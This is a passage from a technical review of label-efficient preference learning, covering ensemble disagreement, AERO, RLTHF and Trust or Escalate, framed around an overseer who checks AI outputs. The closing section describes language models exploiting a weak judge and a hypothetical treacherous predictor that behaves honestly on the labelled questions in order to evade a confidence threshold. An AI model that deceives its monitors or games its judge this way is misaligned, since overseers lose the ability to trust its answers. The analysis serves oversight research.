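In a further experiment, Gleave and Irving trained one model on all the human labels and treated its probabilities as the truth. They then trained new groups of predictors on labels drawn from those probabilities, so they could measure the error on every comparison exactly. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 for three predictors and 0.36 for 42. Even with 42 predictors, disagreement accounted for only 13% of the variation in error.

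Gleave and Irving suspect that the predictors were too alike. Each started as a copy of the same pre-trained model with a new random final layer, and each trained on a random half of the labels. Copies of a pre-trained model need to change only a little during training, which saves many labels but also means the copies tend to agree. Gleave and Irving suggest pre-training several separate models, which would take far more compute.

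The experiments covered only one task, and the methods could choose only among existing pairs of summaries. Writing new pairs to produce disagreement might have helped.

### One system step by step

*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) reports a clearer saving in labels. It trains a language model to write responses that people would prefer, using 20 predictors to decide which prompts need an outside label. A larger reward model provides those labels, standing in for the human.

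1. The language model writes 20 responses to each of 128 prompts.
2. Each predictor votes for the response to which it gives the highest score.
3. AERO measures the disagreement on each prompt by the entropy of the votes. If a fraction $p_j$ of the predictors vote for response j, the entropy is $-\sum_j p_j \ln p_j$.
4. It splits the 128 prompts into a low-entropy and a high-entropy group, using a threshold that it calculates afresh each round.
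5. For a prompt in the high group, it picks two responses and queries. One is the favourite of a randomly chosen predictor. The other is the response whose comparison with that favourite divides the predictors most.
6. For a prompt in the low group, it picks the two responses that the predictors compare with most confidence, and uses their average prediction as the label.
7. The language model trains on both kinds of label. The predictors train only on the labels from outside, because errors could build up if they learned from their own answers.

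The threshold comes from Otsu's method, which engineers devised to separate dark from light areas of an image. For every possible split of the sorted scores, it calculates

$$w_0\, w_1\,(u_0-u_1)^2,$$

where $w_0$ and $w_1$ are the shares of prompts in the two groups and $u_0$ and $u_1$ are their average entropies. It chooses the split with the largest value. Here is an example with six prompts.

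| Prompt | Votes of the 20 predictors | Entropy | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0 | the predictors |
| 2 | 19–1 | 0.20 | the predictors |
| 3 | 18–2 | 0.33 | the predictors |
| 4 | 10–10 | 0.69 | outside |
| 5 | 12–5–3 | 0.94 | outside |
| 6 | 8–6–6 | 1.09 | outside |

Splitting the list in the middle gives averages of 0.175 and 0.907, and a value of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.732² = 0.134. The next best split, between prompts 4 and 5, gives 0.112.

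Because the threshold is relative, the rule would still query some prompts if the predictors nearly agreed on all six, and would still leave some to the predictors if they were deeply divided on all six. Over 1,476 rounds, the share of prompts above the threshold ranged from 19% to 66%. The share averaged 44% in the most disputed tenth of the rounds and 32% in the least disputed tenth, so it depended only weakly on the overall level of disagreement. A relative threshold suits a fixed training budget, but an overseer who wants a label for every serious dispute would need an absolute one.

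AERO queries every prompt for the first eight rounds, which takes 1,024 labels. New predictors start with random final layers, so their early disagreements mean little.

### What AERO saved

Singhal and colleagues compared AERO with several other ways of training the same language models. Online direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, and uses an outside label for every prompt. SEA, the closest earlier method, also has a group of reward models and uses some of their labels, but doesn't use their disagreement to decide which prompts need an outside label.

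The table gives the number of outside labels and the score on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4-Turbo compares each response with a reference response. The score is the percentage of comparisons won, adjusted for response length.

| Language model | Score before training | Online DPO | SEA | AERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8.1 | 8.8 with 64,000 labels | 11.5 with 45,300 | 11.7 with 27,300 |
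| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.1 | 12.9 with 64,000 | 14.2 with 45,300 | 15.3 with 31,500 |
| Llama-3-8B | 29.7 | 40.5 with 38,400 | 44.4 with 27,300 | 44.4 with 18,300 |

AERO used 30% to 40% fewer labels than SEA and less than half as many as online DPO. It scored clearly higher than SEA only on Qwen. The results for the 8-billion-parameter model come from a single run. On Arena-Hard, another test of that model, the style-adjusted scores were 17.2 after training with AERO, 17.7 with online DPO and 17.0 before training, which are too close to rank.

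The methods in these comparisons differ in several ways. The best evidence that disagreement itself helped comes from comparing AERO with a version that queries the same share of prompts but picks them at random, with everything else unchanged. In three runs on the smallest model, full AERO had the higher average win rate at every number of labels the two versions had in common.

Singhal and colleagues also checked the answers that AERO would normally have accepted without a query. In a separate run of 100 rounds, they requested outside labels for 6,381 such pairs. The predictors were right on 4,876 (76.4%), even though AERO had picked the pairs on which the predictors were most confident. A language model can apparently still learn from labels with this much error, but an overseer who gave out those answers would be wrong on 24% of them. The check covered only the first fifth of a normal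 training run of the smallest model, so the error rate may fall later.

### When random choice does as well

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) got a very different result. It also used online DPO to train language models, with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, and compared random choice with active preference learning. This method first picks the prompts on which the language model's own responses are least predictable. Among those, it picks the pairs for which the model implies the largest difference in quality. Reward models and versions of GPT-5 supplied the labels.

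With the same number of labels, active selection did not consistently improve the win rate over random selection, which sometimes did better. Each cycle of selecting, labelling and training also took about 20 times as long with active selection. Oh and colleagues suggest that pre-trained models need only modest steering, and that a random sample of their own responses is varied enough to provide it.

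Active choice did help in one case where training was unstable. When Oh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B to avoid harmful responses, some runs using random choice collapsed, and the average accuracy of the random-choice runs on general tests fell by about 10 to 12 percentage points, depending on the judge. With active choice, average accuracy barely changed. The random-choice runs varied so much that their average is a poor guide to a typical run, but an overseer who can do only one run might value the protection.

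Two differences could explain why AERO beat random choice and active preference learning didn't. Oh and colleagues chose prompts by a single model's uncertainty, which can be high because a prompt has many good responses. Their method also discards the prompts it doesn't choose, while AERO keeps them and uses the predictors' labels. A good choice therefore helps AERO in two ways, because humans label the prompts where their labels are useful and the predictors label the ones they are more likely to get right.

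Random choice also did well in a small test with real people. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) collected 100 labels from each of six users about movement through a maze, then trained on 15 labels at a time. With the users' data pooled, choosing by disagreement between networks scored 122.6 and random choice scored 122.5, compared with 134.6 for training on the true reward. On individual users' data, random choice was slightly ahead. The paper attributes these results to the small pool, since few of the 100 questions would be especially useful. Choosing by disagreement did consistently better than random choice on the original data set, which was orders of magnitude larger.

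*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) matched or exceeded the results of fixed data sets with as little as one sixth of the annotated data. Its new methods select pairs with a large predicted gap in quality, because such pairs are good for training a language model. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) recommends asking about near-ties instead, and offers a label guarantee that depends on the particular problem.

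The two recommendations serve different purposes. In the usual model of preferences, the chance that someone prefers the first response depends on the difference in reward, and this chance changes fastest when the two rewards are equal. Labels on near-ties therefore give the most information about the exact rewards. A language model that needs examples of good and bad behaviour may learn more from a pair in which one response is plainly better.

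### Disputes that a label cannot settle

A drawback of asking about near-ties is that people answer them almost at random. Gleave and Irving attribute the fact that choosing the least certain comparisons failed to this problem. In their data, the randomness of human answers varied greatly between comparisons and was often large enough to hide the uncertainty that more labels could reduce. In theory, disagreement between predictors should distinguish that uncertainty from the randomness, but the disagreement between their predictors was too weak a signal to do so.

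Singhal and colleagues try to remove such comparisons before choosing. Their method, AERO, calculates the entropy of each predictor's probability for a pair of responses and drops the pair if the average is above 0.6. For a single predictor, that means a probability between 29% and 71%. AERO drops a pair if every predictor gives 50%, because the average is 0.69, but keeps it if half give the first response 99% and half give it 1%, because the average is only 0.06. The filter gave a small gain and reduced the training data by about 5.5%.

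This works for training because nobody needs answers to the pairs AERO drops. But an overseer deciding whether to approve a software change can't drop the question just because it is close. AERO also gets its labels from a fixed model that always gives the same answer to the same question, so these experiments didn't test how well the method works with people whose answers vary.

Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. On most of the Atari games, human labels were as useful as the same number of calculated labels, or slightly less useful. Christiano and colleagues suggest that mistakes, inconsistency between contractors and uneven working hours may explain the shortfall.

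People can also disagree because they want different things. The abstract of a 2025 talk at ICML, a machine-learning conference, attributes much of the disagreement between annotators to differing viewpoints rather than error. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) trains groups of eight reward models to reproduce such disagreement. If 70% of people prefer one response, models with about 70% of the group's total weight should score it higher. A single model that always picks the majority's answer can't represent the other 30% of people.

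Disagreement within a group like this is useless as a reason to query. The members differ most on the questions where people differ most, and another person's label only adds one more opinion. The overseer could collect labels on these questions indefinitely without finding a predictor that is wrong. The methods in this reference avoid the problem by taking one person's answers as the standard, but that person must still be consistent.

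### Sending doubtful labels to people

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) starts with labels from a language model and uses people to correct them. It looks for disagreement between the language model and a reward model trained on its labels.

1. GPT-4o labels every pair of responses.
2. A reward model trains on those labels, then scores the same pairs.
3. Where the reward model strongly supports GPT-4o's label, the method keeps it. Where the reward model strongly opposes it, the method reverses the label without asking anyone.
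4. People label some of the pairs on which the reward model's scores weakly oppose GPT-4o's choice.
5. A new reward model trains on the human labels and the most reliable of GPT-4o's labels, and the process repeats.

GPT-4o's labels were 74.7% accurate on HH-RLHF, a set of conversations with an AI assistant. Adding human labels for 6% of the data raised accuracy to 89.6%. On the Reddit summaries, human labels for 7% of the data raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. The gain per human label was 15.9 times as large on the conversations, and 5.3 times as large on the summaries, as when the examples for humans to label were chosen at random.

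Besides choosing which pairs humans would label, Xu and colleagues repeated each human label four times in the training data and left out many of GPT-4o's doubtful labels. With these two measures, five rounds of human labels on the conversations raised the reward model's accuracy from 75.0% to 87.7%. Five rounds gave only 75.8% without the measures and 75.7% with them but without human labels, so nearly all the improvement required both. The random baseline combined its human labels with GPT-4o's labels for everything else, so the 15.9-fold advantage probably reflects data cleaning as well as the choice of pairs.

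On the conversations, language models trained on the corrected labels won 58.1% of comparisons with an earlier version of the model, while models trained entirely on human labels won 55.7%. Xu and colleagues think cleaning the labels removed human errors.

The labels in these experiments seem unusually consistent. Xu and colleagues report accuracies of 91.8% and 89.6% after relabelling the full data sets. If people agreed with one another on only 71% of comparisons, as the experts in *GDPval* did, no predictor could match a single person's answers more than about 82% of the time. Savings may be smaller when people disagree that often.

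In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025) train a router to assign each comparison to a person or a language model, and they report better annotation quality as a result.

### A guaranteed rate of agreement

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) comes closest to the overseer's original problem. Its system chooses between two responses in place of a human and declines to answer if it isn't confident enough. It uses existing models without retraining them and needs 500 human labels to decide when to trust each one.

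One way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it the same question five times, each time after showing it five choices made by a different person. Confidence is high if the five simulated people agree. With this method, the average gap between GPT-4-Turbo's confidence and its actual agreement with people fell from 22 to 9.5 percentage points on one data set.

Most of that improvement apparently came from varying the prompt and averaging the answers, not from imitating particular people. When Jung and colleagues replaced the choices in the examples with coin tosses, the gap was still only 11.3 points.

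Jung and colleagues set the threshold with a statistical test. Suppose the overseer wants the model to agree with people on at least 90% of the questions it answers, and accepts a 10% risk that the threshold is too low. They start with a very strict threshold and relax it step by step, counting at each step how often the model's answers contradict the human labels. If the model answers 200 of the 500 labelled questions at some threshold, it may be wrong on at most 14 of them, or 7%. With 15 errors, the test can't rule out a true error rate above 10% at the accepted risk, so they keep the previous threshold.

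The method is applied to a sequence of models. Mistral-7B gets each question first and passes it to GPT-3.5 if Mistral-7B's confidence is too low. GPT-3.5 can pass it on to GPT-4-Turbo, which can leave it unanswered. The table gives the results on Reddit summaries for a target of 90% agreement, over 1,000 random splits of the data.

| Method | Questions answered | Runs that reached 90% agreement |
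|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo answers everything | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo answers when its confidence is at least 90% | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, with a threshold from the 500 labels but no safety margin | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Sequence of models with the statistical test | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The sequence of models answered almost as many questions as GPT-4-Turbo with the simpler threshold, and it met its guarantee about twice as often. The two cheaper models supplied 56.5% of its answers. On conversations from Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots, the sequence answered 79.1% of the questions while keeping agreement above 80%, and the cheaper models supplied 88.1% of those answers.

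If an overseer sent a human only the comparisons that the models did not answer, a stream of 10,000 summary comparisons would need 4,430 human labels plus the 500 used to set the thresholds, about half as many as labelling everything. The guarantee would still allow about 557 wrong answers among the models' 5,570, and it requires new comparisons to come from the same distribution as the 500. Unlike a regret bound, it directly limits disagreement with people, even when every model shares the same error.

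The evidence in this reference on picking one finished model, instead of combining several, comes from the earlier-described tests on image classifiers by Liu, Xia and colleagues.

### What the predictors cost to run

Methods that save labels usually need more computing. Over three runs on the smallest model, AERO used about 160 GPU-hours (hours on one graphics processor) and online DPO used 67. AERO generated ten times as many responses and saved about 110,000 labels. Those labels would have cost about $9,200 at the price of the TikTok labels, or about $120 at the price of GPT-5.2's labels. That is a saving of nearly $100 or $1.30, respectively, per extra GPU-hour. Whether AERO saves money therefore depends mainly on whether people or models supply the labels.

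Most of the extra computing went into writing and scoring responses. The 20 predictors share one network and differ only in their final part, so adding predictors takes little computing. Separate networks would take much more, although Gleave and Irving's results suggest they might disagree more usefully. Choosing the questions can also take a lot of computing. *ActiveDPO* (2025) calculates how each possible label would change the language model, and compresses the result to about 8,000 numbers per candidate to keep the comparison manageable.

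If each of the 100 predictors in the running example cost as much per answer as GPT-5.2 did for the TikTok comments, about 0.108 cents, asking them all would cost about 11 cents a question. A person charges eight cents to label a TikTok comment, so the overseer would do better to ask a person every time. For the software changes, asking all the predictors all 10,000 questions at the same price would cost about $1,100, little more than two labels from the engineer. Even if reviewing a software change cost 100 times as much as reading a comment, the total would be about $108,000, compared with $5 million for having the engineer label the whole stream.

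Christiano and colleagues noted in 2017 that further reductions in labeling would save little money. For one Atari game, they estimated that computing cost about $25 and that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, so halving the number of labels would save only about $18.

### Tests with deliberate errors

No reward model or judge in these preference experiments errs on purpose. The closest case is Jung and colleagues' coin-toss test, which put random choices into the examples that a judge sees. Random errors are much easier to detect than errors that a predictor deliberately makes only on one important question.

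Several of the experiments put a different kind of pressure on the predictors, because a language model trained on a judge's choices tends to find the responses that the judge wrongly prefers. With a weak judge, Oh and colleagues saw language models win more than 90% of comparisons while their accuracy on general tests fell by more than ten percentage points. The judge's rule stays the same, but training keeps shifting the questions towards ones the judge gets wrong.

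Continuing to collect labels during training helps against this. When Christiano and colleagues collected labels only at the start, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points in Pong but not to score them, which led to very long rallies. Labels collected throughout training corrected such behaviour as it appeared.

A treacherous predictor is harder to catch because it can behave well on every labelled question. In the system of Jung and colleagues, a judge that answered the 500 labelled questions honestly would get the same threshold as an honest judge. If it then gave confident wrong answers, the system would accept them without requesting more labels.
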